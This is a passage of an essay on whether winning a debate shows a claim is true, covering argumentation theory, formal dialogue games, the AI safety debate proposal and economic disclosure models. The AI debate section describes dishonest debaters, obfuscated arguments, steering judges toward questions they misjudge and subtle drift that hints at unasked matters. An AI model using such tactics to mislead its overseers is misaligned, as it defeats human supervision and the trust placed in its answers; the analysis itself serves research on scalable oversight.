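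This is a better argument than Siegel's, since it gives people who care about agreement a reason to care about truth as well. Two neighbours deciding where to put a fence, for example, also want to know where the boundary is if the land registry might later make them move it. Lumer also claims that pragma-dialectical discussions must lead to a higher proportion of false beliefs. He infers this from the design of the rules, not from the outcomes of actual discussions. The inference is plausible where parties share an error, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

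Siegel and Lumer also disagree about whether truth or justification comes first. In a passage that Lumer quotes, Siegel writes that the epistemic theory is chiefly concerned with the support that reasons give to a belief, and only sometimes with gains in true belief. Lumer thinks this is backwards, because people want truth and value justification as a way to get it. He holds that the best way to reach truth is to check the conditions for a claim's truth, and that if justification had no such aim, it would be magic that it led to true beliefs. Lumer's order is the useful one for studying how often winners are right, because it values a justification by how well it leads to the truth.

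### Who decides

Garssen and van Laar ask who decides whether a contentious claim is a known truth or a justified belief. Siegel and Biro reply that a theory of argument may borrow the concepts of truth and justification and leave their analysis to the theory of knowledge. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves open who decides. Pragma-dialecticians also refer the parties to others, since they pass disputed premises on to experts in the relevant field.

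In many cases nobody needs to decide whether a belief is justified. Siegel and Biro give the example that the Netherlands lost the 2010 World Cup final to Spain. Someone who watched the match, read about it and overheard people discussing it is justified in believing this, unless there is evidence of a hoax. The justification depends on the evidence, not on whether anyone challenges the belief. Similarly, a standard can be correct even when nobody present can apply it. The gamblers are wrong about the coin even if nobody in the room knows any probability theory.

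The question is harder to avoid when someone has to say who won. Suppose a statistician tells one of the gamblers that tails is no more likely than heads, and the gambler refuses to accept that the tosses are independent. Lumer objects that the pragma-dialectical rules require people to withdraw even a justified belief if they cannot defend it from premises and forms of argument that the other party shares. He calls this "a sort of muzzling of the informed". David Botting defends pragma-dialectics on the ground that unanimous agreement is generally sound, but he concedes that the rule is too strict.

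But a rule that let people keep their justified beliefs would not settle the dispute either, because the gambler also thinks his belief is justified. Someone would have to find out which of them is right, which is easy for the coin. In 6,400 series of six tosses, about 200 will begin with five heads, and about 100 of those will end in tails.

The two voters have no equally simple test. They could compare the records of handsome and plain politicians, but they would first have to agree on what good government is, and they may disagree about that too. A judge asked to settle their dispute would have to assess the premise about looks using his or her own beliefs. A judge who also thinks that the most handsome candidate should win would accept the premise.

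## What a win has been proved to guarantee in formal dialogue systems

Logicians have designed many argument games in which the rules determine the winner without a judge, so a judge's beliefs cannot affect the result. For some of these games, they have proved exactly what winning guarantees. Most of the theorems are about winning strategies, since anyone can win a single game against a careless opponent. The guarantees differ because the winner depends on different things in different games. In the strongest case, the winner depends on the facts. In others, it depends on logical form, a fixed stock of arguments, the premises the players put forward, or what the players believe.

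### Hintikka's games and truth

Jaakko Hintikka designed games in which the winner depends on the facts. The players start with a sentence and a model, which consists of some objects and a complete list of the simple truths about them. One player defends the sentence and the other attacks it. If the sentence is "A or B", the defender chooses one part and they continue with that part. If it is "A and B", the attacker chooses. If the sentence is about "some" object, the defender picks the object, and if it is about "every" object, the attacker does. For "not A", the players swap roles and continue with A. Each move leaves a simpler sentence, until they reach one with no parts, such as "car 2 has an airbag". Whoever is the defender at that point wins if the sentence is true in the model and loses if it is false.

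Suppose a garage holds three cars. Car 1 has an airbag but bad brakes, car 2 has good brakes but no airbag, and car 3 has neither. The sentence "every car has an airbag or good brakes" is false, and the attacker can win by picking car 3, because the defender must then choose between two false claims. An attacker who picks car 1 will lose, because the defender chooses the airbag. So the defender of a false sentence can win a single game but cannot have a winning strategy.

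A sentence is true in the model exactly when its defender has a winning strategy. The proof starts with the simplest sentences, which the defender wins if they are true in the model and loses otherwise, and then moves to more complex ones. If "A or B" is true, at least one part is true, and the defender can choose that part and win. If "A or B" is false, both parts are false, and the attacker can win whichever one the defender chooses. The same reasoning works for the other kinds of sentence.

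A winning strategy can exist without anyone knowing what it is. The defender of "an even number of cars crossed the bridge last year, or an odd number did" can win by choosing the true half, but a defender who hasn't counted the cars can only guess which half that is. The theorem is also about truth in the model. If the model is a garage's database that still lists an airbag a thief has removed, the defender can win with the sentence "the car has an airbag", even though it is false of the actual car.

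### Lorenzen's games and validity

The German logician Paul Lorenzen, later joined by Kuno Lorenz, developed games that use no model and are meant to find out what follows from what. Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, contrasts these games with persuasion dialogues, in which people give substantive reasons and the available information changes as they talk.

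A proponent asserts a sentence and an opponent attacks it. A player attacks "A or B" by demanding that the speaker choose one part. A player attacks "if A then B" by asserting A, and the speaker can answer with B. A player attacks "not A" the same way, but the speaker can respond only by attacking A. A player who cannot move loses. Neither player may attack a simple sentence, and the proponent may assert one only after the opponent has asserted it, so a winning strategy for the proponent has to work whatever the facts are.

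Who wins can depend on the remaining rules, as it does for the sentence "p or not p". Let p be "the bridge is open". The proponent asserts that the bridge is open or it is not, and the opponent demands that the proponent choose one side. The proponent can't choose "open", because the opponent has not asserted it, and so chooses "not open". The opponent attacks this by asserting that the bridge is open.

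If players may answer only the latest attack, the proponent has now lost, because an attack on a negation has no answer and the opponent's assertion is a simple sentence, which nobody may attack. But if the proponent may revise an earlier answer, the proponent can return to the demand for a choice and choose "open" instead, which the opponent has just asserted. The opponent cannot attack that, so the proponent wins.

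Neither player could have made a better move, so the results differ only because of the rule about answers. With the stricter rule, the proponent has a winning strategy for exactly the sentences that are valid in intuitionistic logic, where nobody may assert "A or B" without a way to establish one of the two. With the looser rule, the proponent has one for exactly the sentences that are valid in classical logic, where every sentence is either true or false. But a proponent who wins either game still hasn't found out whether the bridge is open, even though their last move was to assert that it is.

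A winning strategy in these games can also show that a conclusion follows from premises. The proponent can always win with the sentence "if the most handsome candidate should win, and C is the most handsome candidate, then C should win". To attack it, the opponent must assert both premises, which the proponent can then use to reach the conclusion. The win establishes that the two voters reasoned correctly from their premises, which Biro and Siegel never disputed.

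### Games over a fixed set of arguments

Most everyday arguments are not valid in either logic, because new information can overturn them. Caminada's *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion* gives the example of a computer system that recommends medicine X to a doctor as the most effective. The doctor objects that the patient is diabetic and the medicine could have side effects for diabetics. The system replies that recent studies have found these side effects relatively minor.

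In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to evaluate such exchanges by looking only at which arguments attack which. One of his standards is the grounded extension, a set of arguments that anyone can work out in rounds:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers have all fallen.
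4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes.

In the medical example, the argument from the recent studies is accepted because nothing attacks it. It defeats the objection about diabetes, so the recommendation of medicine X is accepted too. If the doctor knew that the studies had left out diabetics, that would be a fourth argument, and it would defeat the one from the studies. The objection would then be accepted and the recommendation rejected.

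In the argument game for this standard, the proponent puts forward an argument, and the players then take turns attacking each other's latest argument. According to Prakken, the opponent's replies must be at least as strong as the arguments they attack, while the proponent's must be stronger, and the proponent may not repeat an argument. A player who cannot reply loses. In the example, the system argues for medicine X, the doctor objects by citing diabetes, the system responds with the studies, and the doctor has no reply. The proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the opening argument belongs to the grounded extension.

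The rules favour the opponent, so an opponent's win does not prove that the opposing claim is true. If two equally good studies recommend different medicines, a proponent of either medicine will lose, because the opponent can cite the other study and the proponent has nothing stronger. Neither loss shows that the other medicine is better.

A single win by the proponent can mislead as well. Suppose the patient also takes a drug that reacts badly with medicine X, and the system has no answer to this. A doctor who raises only the diabetes will lose the game, even though the recommendation is not in the grounded extension. Caminada and Podlaszewski's *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue* therefore defines a game in which one win is enough. When the proponent claims that an argument should be accepted, the opponent can ask why, and the proponent must claim that all its attackers should be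 rejected. The opponent can question each of these claims and concedes only when earlier concessions leave no choice. The proponent may not give as a reason anything that is still in question, so two arguments that attack each other can't be used in a circle. If the proponent wins such a game, the argument is in the grounded extension, and for every argument in the extension there is a game the proponent wins.

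These games also take fewer moves. Their length grows only in proportion to the number of arguments, while a complete winning strategy for the older game can be exponentially large. Caminada and Podlaszewski say their theorem concerns "what can be defended in rational discussion", and they do not present it as a result about truth.

Dung also defined more permissive standards. Under one, preferred semantics, an argument passes if it belongs to some coherent position that can answer every attack on it. Caminada describes a matching game in which the defender may repeat an argument but the questioner may not repeat a question. Under these rules, the defenders of two rival medicines can both win. The defender of medicine X claims that X is best, the questioner asks how the argument for medicine Y fails, and the defender replies that the argument for X defeats it. The questioner cannot ask again,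 so the defender wins. The defender of Y can win in the same way. A winning strategy therefore shows that a position is coherent, but its rival may be equally coherent. In *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, Fan and Toni prove a connection between dialogues and three standards of this general kind.

### Premises put forward during the dialogue

In these argument games, all the arguments are available from the start. In most real disputes, people introduce new information as they go. *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation* (Prakken, 2001) shows that rules which work well with a fixed set of arguments can fail in such disputes. Prakken tests protocols for two properties. A protocol is sound if, whenever the proponent wins, what the players have said supports the proponent's opening argument. It is fair if, whenever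 what they have said supports that argument, the proponent can still win, provided nobody introduces anything new.

An invented dispute with the structure of one of his examples shows how soundness can fail. A proponent argues that there was a fire in a theatre because the alarm rang, which indicates smoke, and the smoke indicates a fire. The opponent agrees that there was smoke but says it came from a stage machine. The proponent answers that an engineer was testing the alarm at the time, and that the staff always switch the machine off during tests. The opponent has no reply. But if an engineer was testing the alarm, it may well have rung without any smoke, so the proponent's answer undermines the opening argument.

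If players may reply only once to each move, the opponent has noticed this too late, because they have already replied to the opening argument. The proponent wins, even though what the two have said no longer supports the claim that there was a fire. This problem would not arise with a fixed set of arguments, because the opponent could have mentioned the engineer at the beginning.

Prakken solves this by letting players go back and reply to any earlier move if the new reply would change who is ahead. A move stands if every reply to it has fallen, and it falls if any reply to it stands. The proponent is ahead while the opening move stands. In the theatre case, the opponent can now go back and use the engineer's test against the opening argument. Prakken proves that protocols of this kind are sound and fair, but he accepts that this freedom may make the discussion less focused.

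An easier way to get soundness is to feed everything the players have said into a logic program and determine the winner from its output, as several designers have done. Prakken objects that this makes soundness true by definition, and that people may find the verdict hard to follow. It would also leave little reason for rules about who may reply to what.

In his 2005 paper, Prakken extends the approach to dialogues in which the parties can also ask for reasons, concede points and retract claims. A premise now counts as defended if its speaker has not withdrawn it and has answered every request for reasons. Prakken proves that the proponent is ahead exactly when the defended premises support the claim by the grounded standard, but only under two conditions:

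- The players have made every counterargument that they could build from the premises put forward.
- Nobody has conceded or retracted anything.

Both conditions rule out mistakes by the players. Under the 2005 rules, the opponent in the theatre case may use the engineer's test against the opening argument at any time, but if the opponent doesn't think of it, the proponent stays ahead even though the claim lacks support. A player can also lose a winnable game by conceding points. The theorem therefore does not cover the quarrel about Paul's car, where both parties conceded points and Paul withdrew his claim while he still had a possible answer to the point about speed.

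Even a sensible-looking rule can also prevent a party from winning when the premises support his claim. Prakken considers a rule that each party must keep their commitments consistent. In his example, the proponent gives one reason for a premise, and the opponent asks for support. The proponent switches to a different reason, but later needs an argument that contradicts the first. He is still committed to the first reason, so the consistency rule forbids the argument. He can't retract that reason either, because the relevance rule forbids retractions that have no bearing on the result. He therefore has no legal way to win, although the premises support his claim.

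A premise counts as defended if its speaker stands by it and nobody asks for reasons, however poor the evidence. A good premise can count as undefended if the dialogue stops after the opponent asks "why?" and before the proponent replies. Prakken's theorem holds in both cases because it relates the result to the premises that are still defended when the dialogue ends.

### What the parties jointly believe

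People usually know more than they say in a dialogue, so some researchers have asked whether the outcome also matches the parties' combined beliefs. Proving that it does requires assumptions about how the parties choose what to say. Prakken reports that Parsons and McBurney proved in 2003 that, under their protocol, if a dialogue ends with both parties committed to the disputed claim, their combined beliefs support it.

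The result does not hold for every protocol. In *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues*, Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003) study agents stricter than those in the replay of Paul and Olga's quarrel. These agents assert or accept a claim only if they have an argument for it that survives all the counterarguments they can construct. As in the replay, each may also reason from what the other has asserted.

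Their counterexample is abstract, but the two delivery agents can illustrate it. The first agent believes that the timetable lists the bridge as open and that bridges listed as open are open. It also knows that the wind is above 80 kilometres an hour. The second agent knows that the bridge closes in winds above 80. Both are surer of the wind and the closing rule than of the timetable. The first agent says that the bridge is open, since it knows of no reason to think otherwise. The second agent doesn't know about the wind, so it has no argument against the claim and accepts it. Together, they have better evidence that the bridge is closed than that it is open. Neither agent is hiding anything, though one that wanted a particular outcome could exploit the same gap.

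The order of the arguments can also change the result. In another of their examples, adapted here to a parcel, one agent can argue that the parcel will arrive by noon because it is going over the bridge, or because it is going by ferry. The other agent believes that the parcel is going over the bridge and that it cannot be going both ways. If this second agent hears the bridge argument first, it accepts that the parcel will arrive by noon. If it hears the ferry argument first, it can construct arguments against both routes, and it does not accept the conclusion even when the first agent then mentions the bridge. In *Some preliminary steps towards a meta-theory for formal inter-agent dialogues*, Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge also find that outcomes can differ greatly between classes of protocol.

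Agents may also fail to agree on a claim that their combined beliefs support. In an example from Prakken's review, again adapted to the bridge, one agent has strong evidence that the bridge is closed, while the other has only a weak belief that it is open. The first says that it is closed, and the second must reply that it is open. The protocol then requires the first to ask why. The second can only repeat its belief, and a ban on repetition ends the dialogue before the first can present its evidence.

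Parsons and colleagues note that some designers may want agents to be able to win by clever tactics. For designers who do not, they prove that the order of assertions stops mattering exactly when the agents accept all and only the claims that their combined beliefs support. This requires the agents to state everything that bears on the question. Stating all their beliefs would be enough but inefficient, and they found no systematic way to pick out the relevant ones in advance, because a belief might turn out to be relevant at any time.

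Inquiry dialogues show what agents can achieve by cooperating. Black and Hunter give their agents a protocol and a strategy that selects one of the allowed moves at each point. By following the strategy, the agents share the beliefs needed to construct the relevant arguments, including arguments that neither could build alone. Black and Hunter prove that the outcome then always matches their benchmark, the conclusion a single agent would reach with both sets of beliefs. The two delivery agents would therefore combine the wind speed with the closing rule. Not every inquiry protocol has this guarantee, since the counterexample from Parsons and colleagues also applies to their own inquiry protocol. Black and Hunter's guarantee depends on agents following the prescribed strategy, which an agent that wanted to win might not do.

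### Errors that everyone shares

Participants who cooperate fully can still reach a false conclusion if none of them knows the relevant fact. Suppose a coding error in the studies of medicine X hides severe side effects for diabetics. The doctor and the system both trust the studies, so the patient gets the wrong medicine even though every theorem applies. In Lorenzen's game, the system can show that its recommendation follows from the studies. In the grounded game, the argument from the studies stands because nothing attacks it. Under Prakken's protocol, the premise that the studies are right counts as defended because the doctor does not ask for reasons to believe it. Black and Hunter's single agent, who holds all the beliefs of both parties, would believe the studies too.

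A missing fact can do as much damage as a false premise. If the studies are right but the patient has an undiscovered allergy, the participants have no beliefs about it to pool, and no argument about it will appear in the exchange.

Hintikka's game is the exception, provided that the model contains the actual facts. If the sentence is "medicine X is safe for every diabetic patient", the attacker may pick any diabetic patient, even one nobody has mentioned, and what the medicine does to that patient decides the game. The defender therefore has no winning strategy if the medicine would harm even one diabetic patient. But finishing the game requires finding out what the medicine does to the chosen patient, and the doctor and the system were arguing because they could not look that up.

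## The AI safety claim that truthful debaters win

Someone who cannot answer a large question may still be able to check a small fact on which the answer depends. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed AI safety debate, which would use this to supervise AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two equally capable AI systems would debate, and training would reward whichever one a human judge preferred.

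The proposal addresses a gap in ordinary training. People can train a system by showing it how to do a task or, if they can't do it themselves, by judging the result. Someone who couldn't steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still see whether it landed one. But if a system proposes a plan with a flaw too subtle for people to notice, they will reward the plan. A second system could point out flaws, but it might invent them, so the first system needs a chance to reply. Irving and colleagues turned this exchange into a game.

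### The game and its central claim

The two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge picks a winner. The judge's instructions might be "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Like a persuasion dialogue, the game is zero-sum. Once the debaters are trained, people can ask for an answer without running a debate.

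Unlike opposing lawyers, Alice and Bob choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues expect them to be honest because of their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is right, a debater who lies gives the opponent a chance to win. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule in the original proposal under which the judge votes against any debater caught in a lie. In equilibrium, both debaters would then tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

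OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate*, gives an example of why lying might be hard. Two people can see a photograph of a cat, but the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says it is a cat and marks the position of its green eye. Bob, who claims it is a dog, has to say the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green just above or below the spot. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which Alice can reveal. OpenAI's staff played this game informally, and the honest player tended to win. But a lie about an event that left few traces would be easier to keep consistent than one about a photograph, which is full of details that a liar has to explain away.

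### How a debate narrows a question

Irving and colleagues illustrate the narrowing with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge began with a choice among all the places in the world and now has to decide only whether two weeks is soon enough.

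The debaters never list the other considerations, such as beaches or the price of flights. Each is supposed to pick the strongest point, and a debater who changes the subject loses. If Alice responds to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she admits that Alaska was not the best answer. The judge hears only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument, much as a spectator at a game of Go sees one sequence of moves. An amateur can't evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

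Another of their examples, with numbers added here, shows the procedure more precisely. Alice claims there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, but the true figure is 78,498. The judge can do simple arithmetic but cannot count that many primes.

1. Alice must say how many of the primes are below 500,000. If she gives the true figure, 41,538, she is committed to 36,962 in the upper half, which is two too many. If she gives any other figure, she is wrong about the lower half.
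2. Bob picks a half in which her count is wrong.
3. Alice divides that half in two and gives a count for each part, and Bob again picks one that is wrong.
4. After about 20 divisions, a single number is left, and Alice is committed to a false claim about it, perhaps that 999,999 is prime. The judge divides it by 3 and awards the debate to Bob.

If Alice's total and all her later counts are right, Bob can never find a wrong half, and she wins. The judge has still tested only one number in a million, so her win is good evidence for the total only if Bob would have found any error.

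### Why debate reaches further than direct judging

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much work different problems require, to estimate how far debate could extend a judge's abilities. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time judge, a program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

Suppose a delivery firm asks whether a van can visit 50 towns in under 1,000 kilometres. The judge cannot try every route, but if Alice proposes one, the judge can add up the distances. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that such a judge can check. A judge who examines a proposed solution without hearing an opponent can handle only problems in NP.

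Suppose the question is whether White can force a win in a board game with a limited number of turns. A good first move for White proves little, because its value depends on every possible reply. In a debate, Alice can play White and Bob Black, while the judge checks that the moves are legal and sees who wins. Alice wins by playing perfectly if White can force a win; otherwise, Bob can always stop her.

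The question has the form "is there a move for White such that, for every reply, there is a further move...". "Some" and "every" alternate in it as they do in Hintikka's games. Each extra round of debate adds another choice. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By a standard theorem, any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a game of this kind whose ending a polynomial-time judge can check. If Alice and Bob play this game optimally, the right side wins. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

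The theorem applies to debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem shows that a debate can settle questions that would take the judge too long to calculate alone, but it provides no evidence about whether people judge arguments well.

### The 2018 image experiment

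Language models in 2018 could not debate well enough to test the claim in words, so Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The debaters saw a whole digit, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the few pixels they revealed. Irving and colleagues had trained the judge to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke.

One debater always argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. In the main version, both named their digits at the start and then took turns revealing pixels, which they could not fake. The judge chose whichever of the two looked more likely. A search program picked the pixels by trying thousands of continuations against the judge. For each image the liar tried all nine wrong digits, and Irving and colleagues counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine convinced the judge.

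They also tried a version in which the liar didn't have to name a digit, and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures in the last column, which people usually quote, overstate the improvement because the judge chose between two digits in those debates but among ten when judging alone. In the middle column it also chose among ten, so the fairer comparison with six pixels is between 59.4% and 74.4%. This is still a substantial gain, considering that a liar picked half the pixels.

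Most of the liar's wins came from falsely claiming that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules allowed debaters to reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not refute an 8 by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Irving and colleagues suggest that this restriction explains the pattern.

### What the claim assumes

A win is good evidence of truth in this proposal only under several conditions:

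- Both debaters play optimally or nearly so.
- The judge answers the small questions correctly.
- The true answer has a supporting case that an honest debater can find and present within the debate.
- At least one debater defends the true answer.

Training might not produce optimal play. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. The debaters also need to be about equally strong, since a stronger one may get away with lies that a weaker one cannot refute. Using two copies of the same model makes their abilities equal, but one still has to speak first. In the six-pixel game, the honest player won 90.4% of the time when the liar started and 87.4% when the honest player did. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues,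 2025) therefore requires an honest equilibrium that debaters with realistic computing power can reach during training.

The judge may fail even on small questions. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and Irving and colleagues worry that no reply will move a judge who starts out agreeing with a false statement. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, which helps if the judges make different mistakes but not if they share a prejudice. A small question may also be unfamiliar, since a debate about a proof thousands of pages long might come down to one inference full of terms the judge has never seen. Some facts are impossible to check at all. If nobody shows the judge a coin, Alice and Bob cannot usefully debate whether it landed heads.

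An honest debater may know the right answer but be unable to argue for it within the debate's format. A doctor's diagnosis, for example, may depend on ten weak signs that are convincing only together, while a debate follows one line of argument. The debater could state how much weight she gives each sign and let her opponent challenge any of the weights. Irving and colleagues say this works well when the evidence combines in a simple way, such as by addition, but they are unsure about harder cases. For questions that a debate cannot settle, they want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission.

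The honest case may also take too much work to find. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains the error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding the flawed part of an argument may be far harder than constructing the argument. This difference would not affect debaters with unlimited computing power, but it would affect real ones, and dishonest debaters could exploit it with what researchers call obfuscated arguments.

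Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that one debater will always be truthful. The usual reply is that if one debater gives a false answer, the other can win by giving the true one. But the other debater has to know the true answer, and the judge has to be willing to accept it. If the debaters share a mistake, neither has a reason to mention it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) notes that lying requires believing that the claim is false, so a debater can argue for a falsehood without lying. An opponent who looks for signs of dishonesty will not find any in a debater who is sincerely wrong.

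### Correct by the judge's own answers

In the prime-counting debate, the judge's final step is simple arithmetic, so a win under optimal play shows that the winner's claim is true. Most questions about human goals don't reduce to arithmetic, so theorists treat the judge as an oracle, a black box that answers any simple question. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) discuss training a model to write legal contracts, where they say "correctness is defined by human judgement".

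In one example, a researcher asks an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear flaws in their methods. Alice leaves out a study and estimates that three-quarters of people would say it has such a flaw. If Bob challenges her, the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if the share who agree that the study is flawed is close enough to three-quarters, and otherwise Bob wins.

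Under this rule, Alice has to predict what the raters will say. Suppose the study has a serious flaw, but only 10% of raters can recognise it. She survives the challenge if she says 10%, but if she says 90% because the flaw is real, she loses. The review may therefore include the flawed study even when the protocol works as its designers intended.

Li and colleagues treat human judgement as a black box, as they report all earlier theoretical work on debate does. In their protocol, the last small question goes to the oracle, and Alice wins if her answer matches the oracle's. Such theorems show that the winner's answer to the large question agrees with what the judge's answers to small questions imply, so it is true if those small answers are true. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, instead measure a debate's error by how far the winning answer is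 from the truth. By their measure, the caffeine review can fail even if both debaters play perfectly.

How much this matters depends on how often the judge is wrong and about what. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) considers a judge who is wrong on a small share of questions, though nobody knows which ones. He suggests letting Bob overwrite the judge's answers on up to that share of questions. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive that many errors.

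It is hard to decide which questions to count. People might misjudge only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer most of their debates into that 1%. A reader of Irving's post asked how anyone could measure the error rate when the right answers aren't known. One reply was to check how often larger and more expert teams, given more time, disagree with ordinary judges. This would reveal careless mistakes, but not errors that the experts share. In a separate comment, Irving mentions that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes, and that this bias could affect AI safety research itself, where organisations plan to use methods like debate to check work done by AI systems.

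Even a debate that reaches a true verdict by truthful arguments can have unwanted effects. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe and also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance. It can win with accurate evidence chosen to hint at neglect. In their mathematical model, a debater shifts the probabilities it reports too slightly to affect its chance of winning by much, but over many rounds the shifts can reveal a lot about a matter the judge never asked about. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a steady drift across several rounds, which makes this strategy harder but gives the judge more to check.

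## Whether rival debaters have reason to reveal what the judge needs

A debater who presents only accurate evidence can still mislead a judge by omitting other evidence. A rival who has the missing evidence may supply it. Economists have studied when rivals have a reason to do this, and when what they reveal is enough for the judge to decide correctly.

### Evidence the judge can check

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They assumed that the judge can verify what the parties report.

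Some judges can learn what they need without hearing from rival debaters. Suppose an inspector has graded a used car from 1 to 5, and the seller can show or hide the certificate but cannot forge it. A buyer who knows that the certificate exists can treat silence as a 1, so the seller gains by showing any higher grade. A naive buyer, who assumes that the car is average if the seller says nothing, will overpay for cars graded 1 or 2.

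If a rival dealer also has a copy of the certificate and wants the buyer to go elsewhere, the seller will show a 4 or a 5, the rival will show a 1 or a 2, and the naive buyer already assumes a 3. Milgrom and Roberts found that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the judge needs less prior knowledge and strategic skill. When the judge has two options, a wrong choice by a naive judge would go against a party that would win on the full evidence. That party can show all the evidence, so the judge will choose correctly if both parties play well.

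This argument assumes that the party with the better case has all the evidence, and that the judge has time to consider it and understands it. It also assumes that somebody wants the right decision. If two dealers sell cars with the same faulty airbag, neither gains by mentioning it. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the parties' interests are not opposed, a judge may need both competition and a good deal of scepticism.

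Often the parties can prove only part of what they know. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, looked for rules that lead a judge to the full truth even if the judge knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. They found that "surprisingly little" proof is needed if the judge knows the speakers' preferences conflict. One such rule is to believe the first speaker unless the second refutes the claim. For example, the seller might state the car's grade, and the buyer might walk away if the rival disproves it. The rival doesn't need the certificate for this, because a failed brake test that rules out a 4 or a 5 is enough to stop the seller from claiming either.

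Rivalry doesn't guarantee that debaters will reveal what the judge needs if nobody can check their claims. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, treat competitive debate between language models as cheap talk, in which debaters can send any message without penalty and no message proves anything. In one equilibrium, the debaters' messages are unrelated to the right answer, so the judge learns nothing from them. Neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone, because the judge ignores the messages.

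That is the worst equilibrium, and there may be better ones. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) describes a judge who hears from an expert, who knows the answer, and a quack, who does not. In one equilibrium, the expert tells the truth and the quack names an answer at random. No other equilibrium is better for the judge, even in a more elaborate debate, but rivalry between the speakers does not guarantee that they will reach this one.

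### A judge with time for two arguments

A judge may not have time to hear all the evidence, even when it can be checked. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked which rules a judge should set when there is time for only two arguments. Their model has five equally weighted aspects, each favouring one side or the other, and the side favoured by at least three is right.

In one of their examples, an expert has reported which of two television channels, A or B, is better on each of the five weekdays. Two debaters have read all the reports, but the judge has read none. The debaters cannot lie, and each may cite only reports that favour their own channel. A judge who tossed a coin would, on average, choose the wrong channel in 16 of the 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of reports.

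If only the debater for channel A speaks and can win by citing any two good days, the judge is wrong in the 10 cases where A has exactly two good days. A better rule requires A to cite either two good days from Monday to Wednesday or both Thursday and Friday. If A has at least three good days, two of them must fall in the same group, so A never loses unfairly. A wins unfairly only when it has exactly two good days and they form one of the four allowed pairs, so the judge is wrong in four cases.

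The judge does better still by letting A cite one day and B reply with another, under these rules:

| A cites | B wins only by citing |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

If A cites Monday and B cannot answer with Tuesday, the judge learns that Tuesday also favours A, and so knows about three days after hearing about only two. This rule fails in only three cases: A wins unfairly when only Monday and Tuesday favour A, or only Wednesday and Thursday, and loses unfairly when only Monday, Wednesday and Friday do.

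| Debate rule | Cases misjudged, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| A cites any two days | 10 |
| A cites two days from the same group | 4 |
| Both cite one day at the same time, best rule | 5 on average |
| A cites one day and B replies, best rule | 3 |

The best rule looks odd because some replies count under it and others don't, even though all five reports are equally informative. If A cites Monday's or Wednesday's report, B cannot win by citing the other. Glazer and Rubinstein think people already reason a little like this. They told 58 students that an opponent had cited Tuesday's report, and asked whether Wednesday's or Thursday's would make the better reply. About 69% chose Wednesday's, perhaps because skipping it sounds like admitting that it favours the other side.

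The judge and the debaters also need to understand the exchange in the same way. Glazer and Rubinstein describe another equilibrium, which they call particularly natural. In it, A cites the first day that favours him, and B cites the next day that favours her, if there is one. The judge draws sensible conclusions from the days they skip, but makes seven mistakes.

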